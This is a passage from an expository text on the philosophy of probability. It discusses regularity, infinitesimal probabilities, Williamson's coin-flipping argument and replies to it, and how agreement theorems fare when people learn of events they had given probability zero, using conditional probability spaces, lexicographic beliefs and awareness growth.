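The counting proof does not apply to infinitesimals, because they are smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2011) gives every infinite sequence of fair tosses the same positive probability, equal to 1 divided by an infinitely large number that measures how many sequences there are.

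*Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers* (Harris, 2026) uses another system with infinitesimals, the surreal numbers, in which ω is a particular infinitely large number. If somebody tosses a fair coin ω times, the probability of no heads is 2^(−ω) and the probability of exactly one head is ω × 2^(−ω). Harris also considers a man who falls asleep and is equally likely to wake after any whole number of minutes. Each number has probability 1/ω. The odd numbers together have probability 1/2, and the odd numbers above 1 have probability 1/2 − 1/ω.

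Infinitesimals answer some of the arguments for regularity better than others. A person who learns the complete sequence can conditionalize, because she no longer has to divide by zero. But Easwaran points out that dividing an infinitesimal by an ordinary positive probability gives another infinitesimal, so no ordinary evidence can make the claim credible. If it is stubborn to hold a prior of zero for that reason, it is also stubborn to hold an infinitesimal one. The logarithmic score gives no reason to prefer infinitesimals either, since the penalty for 2^(−ω) is ω × ln 2, which is infinitely large. They do help with strict coherence, because £0 is no longer a fair price for the bet, but the fair price is now an infinitesimal fraction of a pound, which nobody can pay.

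### Williamson's argument

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that even an infinitesimal is too large. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and let y be the probability that every toss after the first does. For every toss to land heads, the first must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and so must all the others. The tosses are independent, so

x = y/2.

But the tosses after the first are themselves an endless series of tosses of a fair coin, and differ from the full series only in starting a second later. They should therefore have the same chance of all landing heads, so

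y = x.

Combining the two equations gives x = x/2, and the only solution is x = 0. Hyperreal numbers obey the same rules of arithmetic, so x must be 0 even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed.

Williamson also imagined a second fair coin, whose first toss happens at the same time as the first coin's second toss. Its chance of always landing heads should be x, because it should not matter when the tossing starts. It should also be y, because from then on the two coins are tossed at the same times. A supporter of regularity has to deny one of these claims.

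Ruth Weintraub denied the first in a 2008 reply. She argued that the two series differ physically because the later one occupies only some of the seconds that the full one occupies. Parker (2012) reports in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* that Weintraub compared this to heating one rod for longer than another. By any ordinary measure, however, both series last infinitely long. Parker objects that, on this view, starting a little earlier or later could change the chance of unbroken heads.

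In *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, Howson (2019) finds the mistake in the equation y = x, where x is the probability that every toss lands heads and y is the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. Only one sequence is all heads, but two have heads on every toss after the first, because the first toss can be heads or tails. If all sequences are equally probable, y must be 2x, and x can be positive. Mathematicians had constructed infinitesimal probabilities of this kind decades before Williamson wrote.

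In *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* (2018), Parker replies that Howson compares sets of sequences in a mathematical model, while Williamson compares physical events. Someone who wins the lottery may or may not have tuna for lunch, but that does not make lunch part of winning. Similarly, the first toss is not part of what happens afterwards. Parker derives y = x from the premises that the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and that the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on local circumstances.

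Howson shows that regularity is consistent with the rules of probability, so Williamson's argument cannot refute it without a further principle. Parker provides one that is hard to give up. Howson accepts that infinitesimal probabilities change when one shifts a series of tosses by one place, but thinks the change is too small to matter much to physics. The same change occurs in Harris's example of the sleeper, where adding 2 to every odd number gives a set that has the same pattern but is less probable by 1/ω.

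### A dart and a circle

Parker gives an argument that needs only one throw of a dart, so the trouble does not come only from tossing a coin for ever, which nobody can do. The dart's direction from the centre of the board picks out a point on the board's circular edge. We mark any point on this edge, move one radian (about 57 degrees) anticlockwise, mark another, and continue without end. No two marks coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational.

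Rotating the set of marks by one radian moves each mark to the next one's place, so the rotated set is the original without its first mark. If the throw favours no direction, rotation should not change a set's probability, so the set must be as probable with the first mark as without it. The first mark therefore has probability zero, since even an infinitesimal probability would make the rotated set less probable than the original.

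Weintraub's kind of reply can be made here too, since the rotated set is only part of the original. But we can cut the circle into seven equal arcs, each a little over 51 degrees, and group the marks by arc. A rotation of 57 degrees moves every mark out of its arc, so no group shares a point with its rotated copy. If every group were as probable as its copy, the whole set would be as probable as the rotated set. A regular distribution makes the rotated set less probable, so at least one group must differ in probability from its copy, even though the two have the same shape and don't overlap.

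Parker grants that no established principle of physics guarantees that a perfectly even throw is possible. A supporter of regularity could say that the true laws favour some directions by infinitesimal amounts, which no experiment would detect. The problem is harder to avoid for credences, because someone who knows nothing about how the board is turned would still have to consider some sets of points more probable than their rotated copies.

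Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, defend infinitesimals by questioning how Williamson and Parker describe their cases. They argue that physics might offer at most a vast number of tosses, and that numbering them 1, 2, 3 and so on without end is already a choice of mathematical model. Another model uses an infinitely large hyperreal number of tosses, which has a last toss. Removing the first toss then leaves a shorter series, and nobody should expect it to have the same probability. They also prove that the usual assumptions about a fair spinner, even taken together, do not determine a unique model, with or without infinitesimals.

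This is a fair warning against inferring physical facts from a mathematical model. But it does not settle what to believe in Williamson's case, where somebody tosses a coin once for every whole number. If we may reject that case as unphysical, we also have less need for infinitesimals, because cases like it are what make real numbers seem inadequate.

### Possible, with probability zero

Easwaran would keep the real numbers and give up regularity. Besides probabilities, a person's state of mind includes their conditional probabilities and which outcomes they have ruled out. An endless run of heads and a contradiction both have probability zero, but only the contradiction is true in no outcome. We can therefore call one claim more likely than another if it has a higher probability, or if it is true in all the same outcomes and some others. On this definition, an endless run of heads is more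 likely than a contradiction, and heads on every toss after the first is more likely still, although all three have probability zero.

The definition also implies that an endless run of heads on Williamson's second coin is neither more nor less likely than an endless run on the first. Easwaran thinks that our intuitions support no more than this, and that using infinitesimals is a mistake because it requires us to rank claims that have no ranking.

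Easwaran's definition also has an odd result. Heads on the first toss is exactly as likely as tails, and tails is more likely than "tails, but not followed by heads for ever", which leaves out one possible sequence. So heads should be more likely than this narrower claim too. But heads and the narrower claim both have probability 1/2 and have no outcome in common, so by the definition neither is more likely. Giving the omitted sequence an infinitesimal probability would preserve the difference. Still, the odd result seems a smaller problem than giving up symmetry, since it has no practical consequences.

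Easwaran also argues that hyperreal numbers can't measure such credences. Suppose the tosses continued past all the ordinary ones, up to some infinitely large number N. The chance of N heads in a row should be 1/2ᴺ, and the chance of heads on just the ordinary tosses must be at least that. For any infinitesimal, some infinitely large N makes 1/2ᴺ larger. The chance of heads on all the ordinary tosses would then have to be above every infinitesimal and below every positive real number, but no hyperreal number is both.

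A defender can reply that this shows only that we cannot calculate the value this way, and that we may instead assign a value directly. Easwaran's answer relies on two further premises, that people's credences depend on physical facts and that real numbers can describe every physical quantity. Bottazzi and Katz question whether the second premise is justified.

### More outcomes than infinitesimals

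Infinitesimals may work for the coin, but the philosopher Alexander Pruss proved in 2013 that every number system is too small for some larger sets of outcomes. If there are more outcomes than the system has numbers, we can still arrange them in an order that gives each one a definite place. Each outcome then has a set of outcomes that come before it. Each later set contains every earlier set and at least one more outcome, so regularity requires it to have a larger probability. The sets would therefore need as many different probabilities as there are outcomes, which is more than the system has.

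Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, accepts the proof but denies that it refutes regularity. Pruss fixes the number system first and then finds a set of outcomes too large for it. Hofweber would look at the outcomes first and then choose a large enough number system. People similarly choose numbers to fit what they are counting. The natural numbers suffice for finite collections, but none of them gives the size of the collection of all natural numbers.

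Hofweber cites a theorem that, for any set of outcomes, some hyperreal system allows a regular probability. One can choose this probability to differ only infinitesimally from any given real-valued one. Alan Hájek had objected that letting the number system vary with the set of outcomes would make the theory very different from Andrei Kolmogorov's standard axioms. Hofweber replies that the change is small if only finite lists of probabilities must add up. This answers the objection from size, but a larger number system does not restore the symmetry of the circle.

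### Work since 2025

Several recent proposals extend the standard axioms. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) defines a probability as a ratio between two amounts of evidence, either of which may be infinite. Each of infinitely many equally likely outcomes then gets one unit of evidence and an infinitesimal probability, while an impossible outcome gets zero. *Hilbert's Sixth Problem and Soft Logic* (2026) suggests adding an axiom about infinitesimal events to Kolmogorov's axioms.

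Harris's paper makes infinitesimals less arbitrary. The hyperreal approach depends on objects that mathematicians can prove to exist but cannot construct, and many choices of them would work. But for sets of whole numbers that eventually repeat in a regular pattern, a few simple conditions determine Harris's probabilities uniquely. One condition is that the odd and even numbers are equally probable. Harris notes that for other sets the probabilities need not be unique.

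Pruss (2021), by contrast, argues in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* that real numbers can handle the cases that come up in scientific practice, if one chooses a distribution that is regular enough. Endless tosses and perfect spinners are not among those cases. Nobody now doubts that infinitesimal probabilities are consistent, but people still disagree about whether it is worse to give up some symmetries or to let possible events have probability zero.

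### Overlap without a shared outcome

Two people's credences pass the overlap test for compatibility if there is an outcome to which both give positive probability. Suppose somebody drops a pin at random on a line 100 centimetres long. Alice learns that it landed at most 60 centimetres from the left end, and Bob learns that it landed at least 50 centimetres from the left end. Both give every exact point probability zero, so the test as it stands counts them as incompatible. It would also count two people as incompatible if they both had exactly Alice's credences about where the pin landed.

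The obvious repair is to compare sets of outcomes. Under the revised test, two people are compatible unless one gives probability 1 to a set of outcomes and the other gives it 0. This agrees with the original test when there are finitely many outcomes. Kitaev's measure can be extended too, by replacing the sum of the smaller credences in each outcome with the area under the lower of the two density curves. Alice's curve has a height of 1/60 from 0 to 60 centimetres, and Bob's has a height of 1/50 from 50 to 100. Between 50 and 60, where they overlap, the lower curve has a height of 1/60, so the area is 1/6 and they are compatible.

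The lamps that could produce any two compatible sets of credences about the die also work here. Let f and g be the heights of Alice's and Bob's curves at a given point. Both people start with a prior halfway between the curves. Alice's lamp lights with chance f/(f + g) and Bob's with chance g/(f + g). Seeing their lamp light moves each person to their own curve, and the two lamps have a positive probability of lighting together exactly when some area lies under both curves.

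But failing the revised test no longer proves that two people's evidence conflicts. Suppose Alice learns that the pin landed at most 50 centimetres from the left, and Bob that it landed at least 50. Both are right if it landed at exactly 50, and they fail the test only because that point has probability zero. They would pass if it had an infinitesimal probability instead. Easwaran could also say that their evidence together leaves one outcome open, but nobody could tell this from their credences, because Alice's would be the same if she had learned that the pin landed less than 50 centimetres from the left.

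Infinitesimals do not always improve the test. Suppose one person is certain that a coin has a 30 per cent chance of landing heads on each toss, and another is certain that the chance is 75 per cent. Both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability, so they are compatible about any finite number of tosses, and no such run could make either of them divide by zero. But they are incompatible about the endless sequence, because one is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 30 per cent and the other is certain that it will be 75 per cent. If both gave each complete sequence an infinitesimal probability, they would share every outcome and pass the original test, which would then not reveal their disagreement. With real numbers, the revised test reveals it, and at least one of them has given probability zero to the true long-run share of heads.

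## When an outcome given probability zero occurs

When something happens that a person gave probability zero, they still have to form new beliefs, but conditionalization does not determine what those should be. Two people may adopt different beliefs even if they began with the same probabilities. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Erya Yang and Adam Brandenburger give an example with four outcomes, which we can picture as a parcel in one of four lockers, a, b, c and d.

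Alice and Bob are both certain beforehand that the parcel is in d, so they give a, b and c probability zero. It is actually in b. Alice learns whether the parcel is in one of the middle lockers, b and c, or one of the end lockers, a and d. Bob learns only whether it is in d. The table shows what each would learn and believe in every case:

| Parcel is in | Alice learns | Alice is then certain of | Bob learns | Bob is then certain of |
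|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a or d | d | not d | c |
| b | b or c | b | not d | c |
| c | b or c | b | not d | c |
| d | a or d | d | d | d |

Alice is now certain that the parcel is in b and Bob is certain that it is in c, so she gives b probability 1 and he gives it 0. The rows for b and c show the same beliefs, so each is also certain of the other's opinion, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end. Yang and Brandenburger call this *common certainty*.

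Alice and Bob had the same prior and learned only truths, yet they openly disagree, and Bob is certain of the wrong locker. True evidence never reduces a positive probability of the actual outcome to zero, but this guarantee does not apply to Bob because he gave b probability zero from the start.

Common certainty is weaker than common knowledge. Bob gives probability zero to a, but his evidence does not rule it out, and if the parcel were in a, Alice would be certain of d. He therefore doesn't strictly know her opinion. This alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because if every piece of evidence had positive prior probability, Aumann's proof that people with a common prior must agree would also work for common certainty. Any outcomes that people had given probability zero without ruling them out would have prior probability zero, so they would add nothing to the sums in the proof.

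### Zero divided by zero

The usual formula gives Alice's posterior for b as P(b) divided by P(b or c), which is 0/0. This is undefined because any number times zero is zero, so every posterior for b fits her prior equally well.

The proof of agreement breaks down for the same reason. Let M be the claim that the parcel is in b or c. If q is a person's posterior for b, the proof needs the equation

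P(b and M) = q × P(M).

For Alice this becomes 0 = 1 × 0, and for Bob it becomes 0 = 0 × 0. Both equations are true, but this does not imply that 1 = 0.

Aumann ruled such cases out by assuming that every combination of evidence the two people might receive has positive prior probability. This example violates that assumption, because the combinations narrow the possibilities to {a}, {b, c} or {d}, and only {d} has positive prior probability.

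Evidence of probability zero does not always cause this trouble. Suppose one machine drops pins evenly over the first 60 centimetres of a line, and another drops them evenly between 50 and 100 centimetres. Somebody picks a machine by tossing a fair coin, and the pin lands at exactly 55 centimetres. Each machine had probability zero of hitting that exact point, but their densities there are 1/60 and 1/50, so the odds are 5 to 6 that the first machine dropped it. Any short interval around the point would give the same odds, so the prior is enough to determine them. Alice and Bob's prior does not determine such odds, because it gives probability zero to a, b and c however one groups them.

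### Taking conditional probabilities as basic

In 1955 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi proposed starting from conditional probabilities instead of calculating them from a prior. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) traces the formal idea to the philosopher Karl Popper and the statistician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s.

A *conditional probability space* lists events that a person might learn and gives a probability distribution for each. The distributions must meet two conditions. For every event F on the list,

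P(F|F) = 1.

And whenever E lies inside F, and F lies inside another listed event G,

P(E|G) = P(E|F) × P(F|G).

Under the first condition, a person who learns F becomes certain of F. The second condition is the *chain rule*. When P(F|G) is positive, dividing by it gives ordinary conditionalization. When P(F|G) is zero, both sides of the chain rule are zero, so P(E|F) can take any value the other conditions allow.

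If a man gives probability zero to a card being the ace of hearts, then turns it over and sees that it is, the first condition alone implies that he should become certain that it is the ace of hearts.

In the parcel example, Alice and Bob can both be certain that the parcel is in d. Alice can also hold that if it is in b or c, it is in b, while Bob can hold that if it isn't in d, it is in c. Both sets of beliefs obey the two conditions, so neither has to invent an answer after the surprise. But the conditions give no reason to prefer Alice's answer to Bob's.

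The answers also cover only the listed events. Bob's list contains d, "not d" and the event that the parcel is in one of the four lockers. If he opens c and finds it empty, he needs probabilities for "a or b", which is not on his list. He could have avoided this by listing every set of lockers.

### A ranked list of backups

A person with *lexicographic beliefs* has several probability distributions, ranked from first to last. In *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, Bach and Perea have the person learn by conditionalizing the first distribution that gives the evidence a positive probability. Halpern suggests treating the distributions as hypotheses about how the world works. A person gives up the first hypothesis and turns to the next only after seeing something that had probability zero under the first.

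Suppose each of Alice's distributions gives probability one to a single locker, in the order d, b, c, a. Bob's do the same in the order d, c, b, a. When Alice learns that the parcel is in b or c, she discards her first distribution and becomes certain of b. Bob learns only that it is not in d, and becomes certain of c. If he then opens c and finds it empty, he becomes certain of b and agrees with Alice.

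Such lists are closely related to infinitesimal probabilities, because one can think of the second distribution as having infinitesimal weight relative to the first. They are also related to conditional probability spaces. Halpern reports that, with finitely many outcomes, the lists and these spaces are equivalent if people can learn any possible event and no outcome has positive probability in more than one of the ranked distributions.

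Game theorists use lexicographic beliefs because a player may be certain what an opponent will do and still want to allow for a mistake. Bach and Cabessa (2023), in *Lexicographic agreeing to disagree and perfect equilibrium*, describe a game in which one of Bob's moves is always worse for him. Alice's two moves are equally good for her if he avoids it, but one is better if he plays it. She has no reason to prefer either if she simply gives his bad move probability zero, but she can break the tie by keeping that move in a backup distribution, without thinking it at all likely.

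Conditional probability spaces and ranked lists provide a backup that helps only when the evidence had probability zero. The onlooker who was certain that a stranger's coin was fair would never use it, because even three thousand heads in a row have a tiny positive probability with a fair coin. These methods therefore cannot replace the advice to avoid unfounded zeros.

### Sharing the backups too

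Bach and Perea prove that if people share the whole ranked list and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. In the parcel example, if both people used the order d, b, c, a, both would become certain of b.

If both used d, a, b, c instead, Alice would be certain of b and Bob of a. But Bob would expect Alice to be certain of d. When she told him she was certain of b, he would be surprised again, rule out a and become certain of b.

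Agreement can fail even when the lists are nearly the same. Suppose Alice and Bob each give d all but one millionth of their credence, and Alice puts the rest on b while Bob puts it on c. Both learn that the parcel is in b or c, and each knows that the other has learned it. Alice becomes certain of b and Bob of c, although their priors never differed by more than one in a million on any claim. Bach and Perea show that the same thing can happen at any depth in a ranked list, even if all the earlier distributions are identical.

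They conclude that Aumann's theorem is not robust. This seems right if one measures the difference between priors by the largest gap in probability, but that measure doesn't show that each person gave probability zero to the other's locker. If Alice had divided her remaining millionth of probability between b and c in the ratio 99 to 1, and Bob had divided his in the ratio 1 to 99, they would still have disagreed sharply after the surprise, but further evidence could then have brought them into agreement.

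Bach and Cabessa let people keep a ranked list after learning something, by conditionalizing every distribution that gives the evidence a positive probability and dropping the others. People who shared a list at the start may then agree on the first distribution but not on the later ones. Suppose there is a number from 1 to 4, and the shared list is as follows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
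| First distribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second distribution | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Third distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Alice learns whether the number is above 2, and Bob learns nothing. Whatever Alice learns, her first remaining distribution gives probability 1 to the number being odd, and her second, the backup, gives it probability 0. Bob's first distribution also gives it probability 1, but his backup gives it 2/3. All of this is common knowledge, so they agree for now but know that their backups differ.

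Bach and Cabessa restore agreement at every level by requiring each distribution on the shared list to give positive probability to both people's evidence or to neither's. Without this condition, the deeper disagreement in the example still looks fairly harmless. If the number is 2 and somebody announces that it is not 1, Alice will be certain that it is even, while Bob will give a probability of 2/3 that it is odd. Once she tells him her credence, he can work out that the number is 2.

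### The condition that fails for the parcel

Yang and Brandenburger prove an agreement theorem that does not require a common prior. Two people who have common certainty of each other's credences must agree if three conditions hold:

- Each is certain of their own credences.
- If learning an event would make a person certain of something narrower, that narrower event is also on the person's list of things they might learn.
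- They give the same probabilities whenever they have the same information.

If the credences are common knowledge, the third condition is enough.

Alice and Bob are certain of their own credences. The only event on both of their lists is that the parcel is in one of the four lockers, and given that event alone, both are certain of d. Only the second condition fails. When Alice learns "b or c", she becomes certain of b, but b by itself is not on her list. Bob likewise becomes certain of c after learning only that the parcel isn't in d.

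Yang and Brandenburger fix this by adding the missing events to each list. Bob is certain of "b or c" once he learns "not d", so "b or c" goes on his list. By the chain rule, he would also be certain of c if he learned "b or c" directly, while Alice would be certain of b. They would disagree even with the same information. The original lists didn't show this because only Alice's included "b or c".

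This explains the disagreement well, but it gives Bob less guidance than it may seem to. The procedure also adds to each person's list the events they were certain of before the surprise, and the overlaps between events. Bob was certain beforehand of "b or d" and is now certain of "b or c", so b goes on his list. In the model, he then learns b when the parcel is in b, and the disagreement disappears. But this Bob is better informed than the original one, who learned only that the parcel was not in d.

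The theorem can also apply to people whose priors have nothing in common. Suppose Alice starts with half her credence on each of a and b, and Bob with half on each of c and d. Because their supports do not overlap, no evidence could bring them to agree by ordinary conditionalization. Then both learn that the parcel is in a or b. Bob had given this probability zero, but if he had planned to divide his credence equally in that case, he and Alice now agree. Tsakas (2018) had already proved an agreement theorem for people who share some event on which they condition, in *Agreeing to Disagree with Conditional Probability Systems*.

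### Earman's objections

John Earman thinks these methods only postpone the problem. In *Believing the Unbelievable*, he considers a person who has conditional probabilities for every possible event. Suppose Bob is such a person and learns that the parcel is not in d. He has probabilities ready for anything he might learn about a, b and c. But if somebody then finds the parcel in d after all, no possibility fits both pieces of evidence, and his conditional probabilities give no answer. To be ready for such surprises, he would have to choose a new complete set of conditional probabilities after each thing he learned.

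This objection is too strong if people learn only truths. The actual outcome fits all true evidence, so such evidence never rules out every outcome, and the original conditional probabilities still apply. They stop applying only when someone has accepted a falsehood, as Ruth did when she mistook the reflection of a lamp for a red card. Bob could then return to his original probabilities and use only the later evidence, but he would have to decide which report to drop.

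Earman's other main objection is harder to answer. Many sets of conditional probabilities fit the same prior, and advice to choose one does not help someone who wants to know which. Alice's choice of b and Bob's choice of c are equally consistent with being certain of d. Subjective Bayesians may not mind, since they already let people choose their priors. Earman replies that if people may also choose how they respond to surprises, Bayesians can no longer expect shared evidence to bring opinions together, and so lose one way of explaining the objectivity of science.

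He also considers a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that leaves people uncertain. Suppose a glimpse makes Ruth 95 per cent sure that a card is red. Under Jeffrey's rule, she keeps her conditional probabilities given each colour and changes only the probabilities of the colours:

new P(H) = P(H|red) × 0.95 + P(H|black) × 0.05.

The ace of hearts then gets 0.95/26, or about 3.7 per cent, and the ace of spades gets 0.05/26, or about 0.2 per cent. No card's probability drops to zero. But the rule does not work once somebody has given black cards probability zero, because P(H|black) is then undefined.

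One could avoid the problem by assigning no zero probabilities at the start and never becoming completely certain of any observation. Earman compares this to seeing everything by dim, flickering candlelight. He accepts that some learning is uncertain, but thinks anyone who claims that all learning is uncertain must argue for it.

Some surprises determine a person's new credences whatever the old ones were. Suppose someone assigns an electron a quantum state that makes them certain its spin is down along the vertical, then measures it and finds it up. Only one quantum state gives "up" probability 1, so they must adopt that state, which also fixes their probabilities for every other measurement. Earman proves a general result of this kind, but admits that such cases are not typical. For ordinary cases, he suggests looking either for further principles, such as changing one's beliefs as little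 as possible, or for different solutions for different kinds of inquiry, but he doesn't choose between them.

### An outcome nobody had listed

Conditional probability spaces and ranked lists cover only outcomes that people have thought of. If the parcel is still at the depot and Alice had never considered that possibility, she has no probability for it, not even zero. Roussos (2024) points out in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that orthodox Bayesianism has no rule for new possibilities, because it treats all learning as a change to existing probabilities.

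One proposal, *Reverse Bayesianism*, is to add the new outcome and keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If someone gave each of the four lockers 1/4 and now gives the depot 1/5, each locker also gets 1/5. The rule does not determine the depot's probability, and it leaves old outcomes that had probability zero at zero. If Alice was certain of d and now gives the depot 1/5, d gets 4/5 and b stays at 0.

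The ratios should not always stay the same either. Suppose someone thinks a parcel is equally likely to be in the red locker or the blue one, then realizes there may be two blue lockers. They could reasonably make blue more probable than red, but keeping the old ratio would prevent this. Anna Mahtani argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction of Reverse Bayesianism gives the right results in every case. Roussos proposes working out how the list of possibilities has changed before deciding how to extend one's credences to it.

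Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the rule by allowing a discovery to reduce the probability of some old outcomes to zero. Alice and Bob would need the opposite change, which raises an outcome's probability from zero. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that hardly any general rules of rationality govern how people respond to new possibilities. Stefánsson adds that strict rules do govern how people may expect to respond if they foresee thinking of something new.

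Many philosophers believe that orthodox Bayesians can account for new possibilities only by including a catch-all outcome, such as "somewhere else", and that such an outcome is defective. De Canson rejects this argument in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and defends the view that a new possibility is a finer division of an old one. Someone who gave 1 per cent to the parcel not being in any locker could later divide that 1 per cent between the depot and a theft. Alice and Bob could not do this when they first thought of the depot, because they had given all their credence to locker d.
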